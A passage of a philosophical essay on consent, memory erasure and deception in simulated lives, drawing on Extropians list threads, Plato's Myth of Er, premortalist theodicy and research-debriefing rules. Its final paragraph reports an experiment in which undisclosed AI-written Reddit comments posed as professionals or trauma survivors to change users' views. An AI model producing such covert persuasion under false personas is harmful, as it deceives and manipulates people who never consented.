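An operator could ask what the simulated self would agree to now, rather than hold them to an old agreement. Members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life, discussed this in February 2000. In *Informed consent and the exoself*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) asked how anyone could enter a simulation without knowing it was one and still give informed consent. He thought he might help choose the motives of a future artificial intelligence that would have to deal with requests to do this. An *exoself* is machinery outside a person's mind that can reprogram it. Yudkowsky thought it would obviously violate informed consent to have one's exoself rewrite one's mind from scratch and then lock it in an unbreakable hell.

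Yudkowsky's first solution was subjunctive consent, under which a person counts as consenting if, on learning the truth at any moment, they would still choose to go back in. Nobody has to tell them or ask them. In his example, someone could turn themselves into the heroine of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, forget their outside life and live through the second season, which he noted was not a happy one. He immediately saw that this test leaves open what "you" and "knowing the truth" mean, and how the person and Buffy would blend.

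Yudkowsky's second solution was *overlay consent*, in which the outer self knows the truth throughout, beneath the character. Buffy would still think and feel as though she had no idea that her town was artificial, and would form memories as usual. Yudkowsky admitted that it is hard to conceive of knowing and not knowing something at once, but he could imagine a mind designed to do it. Stirling Westrup replied the next morning, reporting having always pictured this arrangement for sub-selves that needed to act independently, for example to do "anthropological research on humans".

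Later the same evening, Yudkowsky suggested a third method and remarked that only "a real purist" would use the first two. People could change their emotional responses during the stay, instead of forgetting, so that knowing the truth made no difference. They would store the changed responses with the memories so that the experience kept its emotional effect in retrospect. He considered this much simpler ethically and thought it would cover 99 percent of practical uses. The person would know where they were, so nobody would need to deceive them, and they could presumably ask to leave.

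Billy Brown answered that this would work for role-playing but not for simulations meant to explore economics or politics, because outside factual knowledge would be enough to invalidate the results. Brown preferred the overlay, partly because a larger mind could use it to "be" an entire population at once.

By Brown's distinction, the case for erasing memory is weaker for a short visit than for a long study. A visitor who wants a holiday could have most of it with altered emotions and an intact memory, so a reviewer should ask why the operator needs to erase anything. Some visitors will answer that they want to believe the simulation is real. Researchers have a better reason, because a volunteer who knows that the town is an experiment may save, vote and marry differently, however real it feels.

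The other replies were about the artificial intelligence. Dan Fabulich suggested giving it moral intuitions, such as the need for informed consent, as possibilities it could overrule. Yudkowsky preferred to tell it what humans want, and let that settle the matter only if all other considerations were equal. Fabulich replied that they could then leave questions like informed consent to the machine as the expert, but warned that it would be stupid at first. Yudkowsky hoped it could discover the right answers in the nature of reality, but added, "I don't know." None of the replies returned to the question of what "you" and "knowing the truth" mean.

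Overlay consent would restore the right to withdraw if it worked, because an outer self would always know about the study and could stop it. Whether it works depends on whether the outer self and the character are one person or two. If the outer self feels the character's grief as their own, their continuing agreement covers it. But the character must not share the outer self's knowledge, or Brown's objection returns. If the two were completely separate, one person might grieve without knowing about the study while another watched and found it bearable. The watcher's agreement would then cover the grieving person no better than the entrant's signature did. An operator would also have to redesign the volunteer's brain before the study, because human brains are not built to divide awareness this way.

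### A personality that would agree

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in March 2001, in a thread that began with Hanson (2001), *How To Live In A Simulation*. He proposed a stricter condition, that a person may enter a simulation in complete ignorance only if the simulated personality would consent and would be willing to take the true memories back afterwards. He wrote that an ordinary Buffy would not agree to be stuck in "her horrible world". Anyone living as Buffy would therefore have to remember enough of the outside world to keep consenting, so his example from the previous year fails the new condition.

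A few days later, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to people who simulate themselves and want to reabsorb the results. He said they should decide on this in advance and stick to the decision once they have become the simulation. If the simulated person does not stick to it, the original has no right to insist. On this view, an advance decision is not binding by itself, so a Ulysses contract with one's simulated self would have no force.

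The 2001 condition leaves the decision to the simulated self, which is sensible if that self may be a different person from the entrant. But an operator who can write a replacement psychology can also write one that will consent. Yudkowsky joked about something similar when Robert Bradbury claimed that the creators of simulated worlds may shut them down once they are no longer useful. He told Bradbury that he must be a simulation himself, since few other personalities would consent to being simulated and "agreeably fold up" at the end. An operator could actually secure this kind of consent by making every volunteer inclined to self-sacrifice and not very curious.

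The simulated self's past preferences would be poor evidence of what they want if the operator supplied the memories of them. When Yudkowsky mentioned that, for most of the years he could remember, he would not have consented to such a life, Bradbury suggested that someone might have created him the day before with those memories in place. This is more or less what happens to a simulated self with a replacement psychology. A reviewer should therefore ask the operator to justify each artificial trait, and reject any whose main effect is to make the person easier to keep in the simulation.

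### What the simulated self would say

Designing the personality honestly still does not answer Yudkowsky's two questions from 2000. Suppose the volunteer was an unmarried engineer, and twelve years into the study the simulated self is a village schoolteacher with a wife and two daughters. The operator wants to know whether he would go back in if he knew the truth.

One possibility is to tell the schoolteacher the facts without restoring any of the engineer's memories. He would learn about the agreement as if a stranger had made it. He might well choose to return to the simulation because his daughters are there. But he has those daughters only because the operator put him there, and it would be too convenient to count his love for them as approval of the research. His answer could also depend on whether he is told if the girls are conscious. He has a strong reason to go home if they are,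 but he may not want to see them again if they are only part of the environment. An operator who left that out would be more likely to hear that he wants to return.

Another possibility is to ask the engineer, with the old memories restored and the last twelve years blocked. The engineer would probably agree, having agreed before, but would know no more about life in the village than when signing the form.

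A person with both sets of memories would know why the engineer signed and what the schoolteacher's life has been like, so they would be the best informed of the three. But they would not be the person who goes back, because the operator would have to erase the engineer's memories again. On the psychological theory of identity, they might even be a third person deciding for the schoolteacher. The safest rule would require agreement from both the schoolteacher, once he knew everything, and the person with both sets of memories. It would treat a refusal by either as withdrawal.

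Telling someone the truth can also change the reasons behind their decision. Buffy puts up with a great deal because she believes that people will die if she stops. Learning that there is nobody to save would remove her main reason for carrying on. Learning that the monsters can't kill her might instead make her braver. Either way, she would return without the knowledge she based her answer on. Subjunctive consent can establish at most that an informed person would accept this life for someone who must then live it uninformed.

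The words "at any moment" are also very demanding. Over thirty years, almost everyone has some hours in which they would take any exit offered, and many would regret leaving within days. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's condition would rule out the long study and many shorter ones. A reviewer could reasonably look for a wish to leave that lasts several days, as long as a separate rule covers suffering too severe for the person to wait.

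In the 2001 thread, Yudkowsky also mentioned a much weaker rule, under which a period without consent might be acceptable if the person's future self was nearly certain to approve. He didn't expect this to be the right rule. J.S. shows that people sometimes approve later of what they refused at the time. But an operator could be nearly certain of approval only after many earlier volunteers had come out and approved, and the first of them would have had to enter without that assurance.

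### A proxy and stopping rules

Asking the simulated self would interrupt the deception, so someone outside has to be able to withdraw the subject. Soble's proxy, a friend who could refuse on the subject's behalf, made a single decision before the experiment. The long study would need a proxy who watched for thirty years, and probably a successor. *The living will system in mainland China* recommends a similar arrangement, in which people can authorize someone else to revoke their living will in case they can't do so in person.

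Researchers already withdraw subjects on their own initiative. The protocol for a cancer trial, *Adjuvant dendritic cell based immunotherapy (DCBI) after cytoreductive surgery (CRS)*, lets investigators remove a patient for urgent medical reasons, or if the study coordinator decides that stopping is in the patient's best medical interest. But people who have spent twenty years collecting data on someone in a simulated life are badly placed to decide whether to withdraw them, so the proxy who makes that decision should be independent of the operator.

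A friend of the entrant would be an independent advocate but might still be the wrong choice. The friend knew the engineer, who hated giving up, and might leave the schoolteacher inside out of loyalty to the engineer, even though the schoolteacher has never heard of the engineer. A reviewer could appoint a second advocate who never met the engineer and whose only duty is to the schoolteacher. Either advocate could then stop the study.

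Proxies would need rules about when to withdraw someone. Chwang quotes the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 standard for experiments on human beings, which lets a subject stop on reaching a "physical or mental state where continuation of the experiment seems to him impossible". This is narrower than the modern right to leave for any reason, but it suits a simulated self unusually well. The schoolteacher can't want the experiment to end, because he has never heard of it, but he can feel unable to go on, and a proxy can see that.

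The rules for stopping a simulation should be specific. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people there, mostly patients who had such directives and professionals who worked with them. One problem they reported was deciding when to put a directive into effect, which is hard even when the patient is present and can talk about the illness. More specific directives helped. For a simulated life, the rules might require the operator to stop the simulation immediately if the simulated self is tortured or attempts suicide, and to stop it after a month of severe depression that treatment inside the simulation has not relieved.

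Leaving can also do harm. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out that healthy volunteers who are deliberately infected for a study may put themselves and others at greater risk if they withdraw while infected. If a schoolteacher who has just lost one daughter were taken out of the simulation, he would lose his wife and other daughter too. It would often be kinder to help him inside, by sending a good doctor or curing his illness, though this means more secret interference in his life and some loss of data. The operator should take him out if this help fails, or if the simulation itself is causing his distress.

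A proxy who watches only for distress will also miss contented people who would leave if they knew the truth. The schoolteacher could be cheerful and still be furious if he learned that he was the subject of an experiment.

### Periodic waking

The only way to find out whether a participant would stay in the simulation if they knew the truth is to wake them, tell them everything and ask. If they want to leave, they leave. If they want to go back, the operator erases their memory of the conversation and returns them to the simulation. Their answer can still mislead, because a person who has just lost their whole world may not know what they want. Customers of Nozick's experience machine also come out every two years, but only to choose new experiences.

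Suppose, as an invented example, that the long study has fifteen reviews, a little under two years apart, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of misreading the person's wish. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 54 percent. If each review had a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one would still be about 14 percent.

The harm these errors do depends on what the person wants. If the schoolteacher would always choose to stay, every error removes him wrongly, and he has about a 54 percent chance of losing his family by mistake before the thirty years are up. If he comes to want to leave, the next review has only a 5 percent chance of missing it, but a miss keeps him there almost two more years. The operator could ask twice at each review and remove him only if both answers seemed to be no. This would cut the chance of a wrongful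 removal over the whole study to about 4 percent, but nearly double the chance of missing a real wish to leave, to almost 10 percent at each review. Either error overrides what he wants, so no schedule of reviews is safe for everybody.

All these figures assume that the errors are independent. If the reviewers consistently misunderstand this man, they may make the same mistake fifteen times, and asking twice won't help. Different people should therefore carry out different reviews, without seeing the earlier conclusions.

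Reviews are also too infrequent to deal with emergencies. Someone who became desperate at a random time would wait eleven months on average for the next one, so the operator would still need stopping rules between reviews.

Waking also has drawbacks. The schoolteacher would go through the same shock up to fifteen times, each time as if it were the first. Each return to the simulation requires another erasure, and if each erasure carried an independent 1 percent risk of lasting damage, the combined risk over fifteen would be about 14 percent. In a communal simulation, his wife would notice that he had gone. The operator would have to pause the whole world or invent a reason for his absence, which would mean lying again to someone who may never have agreed to be deceived.

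He would also need time to think. Schaefer and Wertheimer mention that American law gives people three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman. He should surely have at least as long to decide whether to go back, and three days at each review would add up to only 45 days in thirty years.

Someone other than the operator should put the question to the schoolteacher. Schaefer and Wertheimer accept that researchers may ask subjects why they are leaving, but warn that persuasion can turn into something like bullying when one side has more knowledge and status. The schoolteacher has just learned that the operator controls everything he has ever known, so even a mild suggestion could sound like an order.

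Payment could also distort his answer. Schaefer and Wertheimer see nothing unfair in paying people only if they complete a study, just as someone might pay a painter only for a finished portrait. The fee can't influence the schoolteacher while he is inside, because he doesn't know about it. But if he wakes in the twenty-eighth year and learns that he would lose the whole fee by leaving, he may go back for the money. The operator should pay for each year as the volunteer completes it.

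The first waking for review should come early, perhaps after a month, when the volunteer knows something about the simulation but has not yet built much of a life there. Later reviews could be less frequent. A short visit ends before a review would be worth the disruption, so it needs only an outside observer who can stop it if the visitor is badly frightened or hurt.

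## Inhabitants who never agreed, and agreements nobody remembers

The schoolteacher in the long study was once an engineer who signed a consent form, but his wife may be a created inhabitant, a conscious mind that began inside the simulation. If so, nobody asked her to take part, and nobody could have asked her before the study started because she didn't exist yet.

His signature released the operator from its duty not to deceive him, but he could not waive that duty on his wife's behalf. She falsely believes that he grew up in the next valley, because he told her so, sincerely relying on memories that the operator wrote. She also married him without knowing that he would leave when the study ended.

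Suppose the town has 2,000 conscious created inhabitants. Over thirty years, the operator deceives them for 60,000 person-years in total and the volunteer for thirty. A reviewer who read only the volunteer's consent form would have checked consent for about 0.05% of the deception. If the other inhabitants were volunteers too, each could sign a form, but the operator would have to disclose on it that they would unknowingly mislead one another.

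Dainton thinks the objection to deceiving people has considerable force against a rerun of all human history, which would put billions of people in the wife's position.

### Whether existence makes up for the deception

Dainton imagines that future simulators might defend themselves by admitting that the deception is wrong but denying that it is serious enough to outweigh "the boon of existence". He doesn't endorse this reply, and thinks simulators might equally well be persuaded by the objection to deception and decide not to run the simulations. But he gives the best case for the reply, which is that human history contains immense happiness as well as immense misery, and most people are glad on balance to have existed. People in a rerun of that history would feel the same way, so it might even be wrong not to create them.

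Even if most people are glad to be alive, a faithful rerun of history would include every two-year-old who died of smallpox and everyone whom slave owners worked to death. Existence may not have been good for them, and it doesn't help them that others were glad to be alive. An operator who could remove such lives from the simulation but kept them for the sake of accuracy would be seriously at fault, even without the deception.

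The reply is also weak for people whose lives go well, because it treats two acts as one. The operator creates people and then hides the truth from them, and they owe their existence only to the first act. Parents who gave their daughter a happy life can't cite that as a defence if they empty her bank account when she is thirty.

The operator could answer that without the deception, these people would never have existed. A population that knew it was simulated would not be repeating human history, so nobody would have built that simulation. Parfit called this kind of difficulty the non-identity problem. It is hard to explain how a choice harms someone who would not otherwise have existed and whose life is worth living.

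This is a good answer to the complaint that the operator should never have started the simulation, but it doesn't cover what happens later. Once the inhabitants exist, the operator decides every day whether to go on deceiving them. Telling them the truth would spoil the research, but it would not undo their existence. The operator might reply that it would switch off a spoiled simulation, but then the inhabitants' lives depend on the deception only because the operator is prepared to end those lives.

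Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, tests the benefit of existence differently, by considering whole brain emulations. These are software models of particular brains, detailed enough to be conscious if some popular theories of mind are right. Even if such minds never suffered needlessly, they would depend on whoever controlled the hardware, who could erase, alter or copy them. Chomanski borrows a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. Airline passengers choose to be vulnerable to the pilot when they board, but an emulation never chose its dependence. It may stay as dependent as a small child for its whole life, despite having an adult's mind.

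In Chomanski's main example, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have one of many frozen embryos turned into a child who will probably have a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality and moods, or kill the child instantly. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo never develops. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone, including him, always does what justice requires, but that accepting would clearly be wrong in a world where people enjoy hurting one another. The real world is somewhere in between, so whether he may accept there depends on what stops people from abusing their power.

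Existence can therefore justify making someone vulnerable without their consent, but only if others can be trusted not to exploit that vulnerability. An operator is in a worse position than Balthasar. The genie set Balthasar's terms, but the operator sets its own when it decides that the inhabitants will live deceived or not at all. The device in Balthasar's case may also never be misused, whereas the operator of a deceptive study uses its power over the inhabitants' beliefs from the first day.

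### Asking someone who does not exist yet

Research rules normally require consent before a study begins. Nobody can follow this rule when the research includes making a mind, because the mind can't agree to being made until after it exists. Read literally, the rule prohibits creating any conscious inhabitant for research. Asking afterwards doesn't solve the problem, since some inhabitants may say no, and consent exists largely to protect people who would refuse.

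Parents also create people without asking, and few of us think they do wrong, but parents are not usually testing a hypothesis on the child. The experiment, rather than the act of creation, seems to need permission, and an operator can ask for that as soon as the inhabitant can understand the question. The schoolteacher's wife could have given a sensible answer at eighteen if she was born inside the simulation, or on the day she was created if the operator made her as an adult. After that, an operator who says nobody could have asked her is making an excuse.

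*We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans*, an interview study, presented people who work in animal research with a scenario in which aliens experiment on humans without asking them. One participant said that researchers who share no language with their subjects can still look for signs of assent or dissent. Another thought researchers should work only with individuals who are able to agree.

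Looking for signs would help the schoolteacher's wife only if she were visibly unhappy. The more useful suggestion is that the operator fill the town with volunteers or with characters who are not conscious.

An operator might also try to avoid the problem by copying willing people. An emulation of an adult could wake up remembering that she had agreed to everything, which a created inhabitant could not. But if the operator then erased that memory and gave her a villager's past, she would be in the same position as an entrant after total erasure. Her consent would be open to further doubt because the person who signed would still be living outside the simulation.

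### What hypothetical consent can do

The operator might claim instead that the inhabitants *would* have agreed if anyone could have asked them, but someone who has never existed has no values from which to work out an answer. To imagine a soul deciding whether to become the schoolteacher's wife, you have to give it preferences first, and its answer will depend on how timid or bold you make it. Doctors rely on a similar claim when they operate on an unconscious stranger after a car crash, but they know roughly what people want and can learn more from the stranger's friends and past.

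Once she exists, a better question is what she would say if she learned the truth. This is the same test as subjunctive consent for entrants, except that she has no earlier agreement for it to confirm. She would probably rather have lived in the simulation than not at all. But that compares only two options, and the operator excluded a third, living there knowing the truth. A woman trapped under rubble would agree to give a rescuer her house, but a rescuer who digs her out without asking is not entitled to it.

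The doctors' reasons for going ahead without consent also don't apply to the long study. Doctors operate for the patient's benefit, can't wait, and guess at her wishes only until she wakes up. The study's operator is mainly trying to benefit science and can ask for consent at any time, losing only data by doing so.

An operator who guesses whether inhabitants would consent is likely to be wrong about more people as the population grows. Suppose the operator is right that 99 percent would agree. With one inhabitant, the operator has a 1 percent chance of deceiving someone who would reject the deception. With five billion, the operator is deceiving fifty million such people and doesn't know which ones they are.

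Hypothetical consent is more useful for rejecting proposals than for approving them. Dainton mentions a virtual world in which everyone suffers perpetual, pointless torment. No inhabitant would agree to be there, so a reviewer can reject a proposal to create it without consulting any of them.

### Protection without consent

If the inhabitants can't consent, something else has to protect them. Chomanski doubts all of the obvious safeguards. Governments could license people who create minds, as some philosophers want them to license parents, but interest groups might take over the licensing. Inspectors could check on the minds afterwards, but several studies of child protection investigations found no effect on children's wellbeing. Review boards could oversee the research, but there is little solid evidence that they protect current research subjects. Citizens could challenge bad rules, but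 they might not make the effort to learn about them.

He argues that inspectors and board members are as fallible as the people they watch, so protection shouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. He prefers to let emulations choose their protectors. They could earn money and pay competing agencies, or move their citizenship to whichever country treated them best in return for their taxes.

A deceived inhabitant can't do either of these things. The schoolteacher's wife can't hire an agency in an outside world she doesn't know exists. Chomanski accepts that his solution fails for emulated cats and dogs, which can't sign contracts, and suggests that other people should be able to sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Plaintiffs might then hope to find abuse, so he adds that insurers could develop ways to limit the temptation. An intelligent adult who has been deceived can't defend herself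 any better than a cat can, so she would need the same arrangement. Outsiders could bring such a case only if the operator had to let them see what was happening inside.

Telling her the truth would be better, but it does not fit the long study. If the operator told every created inhabitant at eighteen and let them choose whether to stay, those who stayed would know what the schoolteacher doesn't, and his wife would have to deceive him or ruin the research. A reviewer should therefore not allow conscious created inhabitants in a study that depends on deceiving a volunteer. The operator could instead recruit 2,000 people for thirty years, which would be very difficult, or use neighbours who are not conscious, but then the volunteer would spend half a lifetime alone without knowing it.

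### "You agreed to this before you were born"

An operator could tell anybody inside the simulation that they had agreed to it before they were born. The schoolteacher did agree, before the life he remembers began, but his wife never did. Neither of them can remember agreeing, so neither could tell whether the operator was lying.

People have long claimed that everyone chose their life before birth and then forgot choosing it. The Myth of Er, which ends Plato's *Republic*, is about a soldier who dies in battle, revives on his funeral pyre twelve days later and describes what he saw. Souls who have spent a thousand years being punished or rewarded for their last life gather to choose another. A Speaker throws lots to decide the order, then lays out far more lives than there are souls, including those of tyrants, athletes and animals. In Paul Shorey's 1930 translation, the Speaker announces,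 "The blame is his who chooses: God is blameless." When everyone has chosen, the Fates make the choices irreversible. The souls cross a burning plain, drink from the River of Unheeding and forget everything, and at midnight an earthquake carries them off to be born.

This has serious faults as a consent procedure. The soul with the first lot chooses the greatest tyranny before reading its description properly, then discovers that he is fated to eat his own children. He beats his breast and blames chance, the guardian spirits and everything except himself. Plato considers this unfair, since the Speaker had warned whoever went first to be careful. But the soul apparently regrets his choice while the others are still choosing, before the Fates have confirmed anything, and nobody lets him choose again.

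The descriptions cover wealth, health, looks and birth but leave out character, "because the soul is inevitably altered by the different lives it chooses". The souls can't find out what sort of people they will become. An entrant about to receive a replacement psychology has the same problem, but the operator writing that psychology could describe it to them.

The worst problem is that every soul except Er has to take a life. A choice therefore shows only which of the remaining lives the soul preferred, not that it wanted to be born. Odysseus, who chooses last, comes closest to a convincing decision. Remembering his old troubles has cured him of ambition. After a long search he finds the quiet life of a private citizen, which the others have ignored, and says he would have chosen it even if he had gone first.

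Some philosophers of religion now use a similar idea to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits evil. In *The premortalist free will defense* (2024), Spiegel considers the possibility that souls talked with God before birth and chose their earthly lives, including the hardships they would need to develop a certain character. Hronich (2024) builds on this defence in *Premortalism and the Problem of Involuntary Suffering*. *How reincarnations can resolve moral issues for non-sufferer-focused theodicies* reports that many philosophers, including theists, object that a God who makes one person suffer involuntarily and undeservedly for someone else's benefit is using the sufferer merely as a means. The premortalist defence could answer this objection, because suffering is not involuntary if the sufferer agreed to it beforehand.

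Wollen's blog essay *The Pre-Existence Theodicy* proposes that before birth, each of us waived our rights against God for a short time on earth. Spiegel writes that a person chose in advance "all of the pain and suffering she experiences in this world". Wollen thinks this goes too far. Someone who had agreed to all of her suffering would have agreed to every beating and robbery in it, so nobody who attacked her would have violated her rights. Wollen therefore limits the agreement to God's part in the suffering, whether God causes it or merely allows it. A consent form for a simulated life needs the same limit, so that the schoolteacher's agreement with the operator does not permit another volunteer to burgle his house.

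Wollen then considers whether anyone could validly consent to a request from a far more powerful being. A client may be unable to consent to sex with her therapist, and the difference in power might explain why. Wollen replies that if a perfectly loving God asked you for a single leg hair and promised not to punish a refusal, your consent could surely be valid. Following the philosopher David Boonin, Wollen suggests that the problem in the therapist's case is instead that the client may fear what will happen if she refuses. This seems right, and it means a reviewer can check what the entrant stood to lose by saying no.

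Another objection is that souls who have never suffered horribly can't know what they are agreeing to. Wollen answers that they could learn in small steps. If the worst pain you have felt measures 10 on some scale, you can understand and accept 10.1. Someone who has never felt pain could begin with a pinprick, after an all-knowing and truthful being had promised that they would not regret it. God could teach them about pain in this way, get their permission and then wipe their memories.

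At that rate, going from 1 to 10 takes ninety lessons, so much of the suffering would come before the consent. It is also doubtful that grief for a child is just a larger amount of something one can learn from a needle. It would be more sensible to give entrants a few short trial stays, which they would remember when deciding about the thirty years. Remembering suffering can make people choose more carefully. In Plato's myth, the souls who came down from heaven had forgotten about suffering and made most of the careless choices, while those who had suffered under the earth took their time.

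These replies depend heavily on God being loving, truthful and all-knowing. An operator can't promise that the volunteer will have no regrets, and may have reasons to hide what it knows.

Wollen's reply on memory is the least helpful to an operator. Wollen admits to not knowing why nobody remembers the agreement, but argues that believers already need some explanation of why God leaves people so ignorant, and that it will probably cover this too. That may be acceptable to someone already confident that God exists and is good, but a reviewer has no such confidence in an operator. Wollen also postpones the main question about entrants, which is whether people can consent to what will happen after they lose their memories.

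A reader who commented on the essay objected that people must be able to withdraw consent, and that someone who cries out to God during torture has "no cosmic safe word". People do make binding agreements, so consent doesn't always have to be revocable, but the objection is much stronger when the person can't remember agreeing. The same reader asked what happened to the souls who refused. If their only alternative was not to exist, God had given them a poor choice even though a world without extreme suffering was available. The deceived inhabitants of a simulation could make a similar complaint about the operator.

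### Proof of a forgotten agreement

If erasure works, a person who agreed and then had the memory erased won't remember agreeing, and neither will a person who never agreed. The missing memory is equally likely in both cases, so a reviewer can't use it to judge whether the person consented. A reviewer who thought beforehand that one in ten claims of prior consent was true should still think so after learning that the person remembers nothing. The missing memory is not evidence for an operator's claim that the erasure went well or for a critic's claim that the operator is lying.

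An inhabitant's recovered memory of agreeing to enter a simulation is weak evidence that they did agree. An operator who can give someone false memories of a childhood can also give them a false memory of signing a consent form. Proof of consent has to be something the operator could not have made up later.

In the myth, Er's testimony is the proof that the souls chose their lives. The judges tell him to watch everything and report it, and they forbid him to drink from the river that makes the others forget. He is a fairly good witness because he made no choice himself and so has none to defend. But he is only one man, and he can't say how he got back into his body. For a simulated life, a reviewer should require a recording of the operator's whole conversation with the person about the simulation, a signed copy of the terms, and evidence such as fingerprints that the person in the machine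 is the one who signed. An independent institution should receive all of this before the person's memory is erased.

The record has to contain the terms as well as the signature. If the schoolteacher's daughter dies, someone must be able to look up whether the engineer accepted that risk. The operator can't establish this by showing only that he agreed to "a simulation," without specifying which one.

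The institution should also have evidence that the entrant understood the proposal and was free to refuse it. The recording could show them explaining it in their own words, including the worst parts. A gap of several weeks between the full description and the signature would give them time to notice anything like the tyrant's children. They should be able to withdraw until the erasure starts. The institution should record what they would have gone back to if they had refused, because a signature is weak evidence of a free choice if the operator was also their employer or held their debts.

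Finally, the simulated self needs a way to challenge the agreement, as well as a way to leave. Someone may ask to leave because they have had enough, even if they accept that the agreement was valid. Challenging it means claiming that it never bound them, because the operator forged it, pressured the entrant or left something out. The outside advocate who can stop the simulation should also be able to make this challenge, since the simulated self usually won't know there is anything to dispute.

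Sometimes the simulated self will find out, perhaps because the operator wakes them for a review or makes a mistake. Showing them the record inside the simulation would prove nothing, because the operator controls everything they see there. If the village solicitor produced a film of a stranger signing papers, the schoolteacher could not tell whether it was fake. He should be able to leave the simulation and question people who do not work for the operator. They should hear him before anyone restores the engineer's memories, because the person with both sets of memories may take the engineer's side.

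When it is unclear whether someone agreed to enter a simulation, the operator should have to prove that they did. It would be unreasonable to ask the simulated person to prove that they didn't, since the operator erased whatever that person might have known about it. If the operator can't produce a record of the agreement, the reviewer should treat the person as someone who never agreed and stop the deception. The same rule protects the schoolteacher's wife if an operator tells her that she chose all this before she was born, because no one outside the simulation will find a signature or a body for her, or any sign that she existed before it began.

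## Whether disclosure is owed when the simulation ends

When the long study ends, the researchers have thirty years of data and no longer need the schoolteacher to believe in his village. Standard 8.07(c) of the APA code requires psychologists to explain any deception that was an integral part of an experiment "as early as is feasible", preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

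Those two dates could be decades apart if volunteers enter the long study at different times. An operator might want to withhold the truth from the first volunteer until the last one leaves, but it could hardly claim that telling him sooner was not feasible.

Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing in general, requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know the participants have. If "scientific or humane values" justify delaying or withholding this information, psychologists must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that their procedures have harmed someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimize that harm.

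Standard 8.08 lets psychologists withhold information about a study when scientific or humane values justify it, but 8.07(c), which covers deception, has no such exception. On a strict reading, an operator could therefore cite those values to withhold a study's findings in some cases, but not to hide from participants that they were deceived.

Other rules do not always require a debriefing. Radford University's *Deception or Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024) says debriefing may be inappropriate if it could do more harm than the deception, though the review board must then document its reasoning. Under the federal regulations, a board that approves a false or incomplete consent form must ensure that subjects get further information afterwards, but only "whenever appropriate". *Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013) notes that regulators can therefore permit deception with or without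 a debriefing.

The draft revision that APA released in 2024 would keep the duty to explain deception but weaken the other debriefing duties. Psychologists could delay or withhold debriefing information whenever the research protocol justified it, and the draft no longer mentions scientific or humane values. They would have to correct only the misconceptions about the research that participants *express*. After a simulated life, participants would have no reason to mention most of their false beliefs, even though the operator knows every one it planted. A volunteer who still believed she once had a brother who drowned might have to mention him before anyone was required to correct her.

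### What the explanation is for

In a passage that Um quotes from *Forgoing Debriefing in Deceptive Research*, Sommers and Miller (2013) give debriefing four purposes. It removes participants' false beliefs and gives them the truth they are owed. It deals with their distress. It makes investigators justify the deception to the people they deceived. It also restores some of participants' autonomy by letting them withdraw their data.

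Miller, Gluck and Wendler (2008), in *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research*, base their account of debriefing on the idea that investigators are accountable for deceiving subjects. They consider deception a *prima facie* wrong, which counts against a study even if the study's value outweighs it. They therefore argue that researchers should explain what they did and why, apologize for infringing the principle of respect for persons, and offer to remove the subject's data.

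Replying in the same journal issue, Benham's *Moral accountability and debriefing* (2008) denies that researchers owe an apology in most kinds of research. Benham sees debriefing as a chance for researchers to define their relationship with participants more fully, which they can do without remorse for their methods.

If the deception was authorized, Benham seems right about the apology. Um distinguishes stealing money from borrowing it by whether the owner gave permission. Borrowers don't apologize when they return the money, and an operator who apologized to the engineer for doing what the engineer had agreed to would imply that the agreement didn't count. Thanking the engineer, who volunteered, would be more suitable. Um argues that researchers can't properly thank the subjects of ordinary deceptive studies, any more than a thief can thank a victim, because those subjects never volunteered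 for what happened to them.

The duty to explain survives, but it now rests on the terms of the entrant's consent. Wendler's consent form promises that the investigator will explain the deception at the end, and an entrant who signs something similar has agreed to be deceived only until then. An operator who says nothing when the simulation ends breaks that promise and continues the deception without permission. Explaining why this is wrong requires no theory of wrongdoing or of relationships.

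The researchers still owe an apology for anything outside the agreement, such as extending the study by a year or allowing a worse illness than the consent form described. They may also owe the schoolteacher an apology even if they kept every promise to the engineer. If the two are different people, the schoolteacher authorized nothing, and Miller, Gluck and Wendler's account applies to him in full. The researchers could then thank the engineer and apologize to the schoolteacher, though this would sound odd to someone who remembers being both.

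Benham's emphasis on the relationship between researcher and subject is also more useful here than in an ordinary experiment, where the two have barely met after an hour in a laboratory. After thirty years, the researchers know the schoolteacher better than his friends do, but he has never heard of them. Someone has to tell him they exist before he can decide what he wants from them or whether he wants to see them again.

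The right to withdraw data is harder to assess. Northern Illinois University tells its researchers that offering this right compensates for the lack of informed consent beforehand. By that reasoning, an entrant who gave informed consent has nothing to be compensated for. But when the engineer agreed to the collection of data, nobody could predict what the researchers would see. The data now include a marriage, perhaps an affair, and whatever the schoolteacher said to his dying father.

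The University of Toronto recommends debriefing participants fully and then asking them again for consent to use their data. The APA code similarly lets psychologists in deception studies record people's voices or images without asking first, as long as they get consent during the debriefing to use the recordings. A reviewer should require renewed consent after the debriefing for the most private material, so that the operator can't treat a bewildered person's silence as permission. For figures such as hours worked or money saved, permission given at the start might be enough.

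In a communal simulation, removing one person's data can damage another's. If the schoolteacher's wife is also a volunteer, every quarrel between them is in both their records. The researchers could delete his words and keep hers, but a reader would easily guess much of what he had said. The operator should decide before the study who can veto shared material, and the simplest rule is that either spouse can.

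### Disclosure without prior consent

People in a recent experiment on the discussion site Reddit were in the opposite position to the usual entrant, because they had not agreed to take part but eventually learned that they had been research subjects. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They used AI to write comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and tested whether the comments changed anyone's mind. The comments did not reveal that AI had written them, and some of the accounts posed as professionals or as people with a history of trauma.

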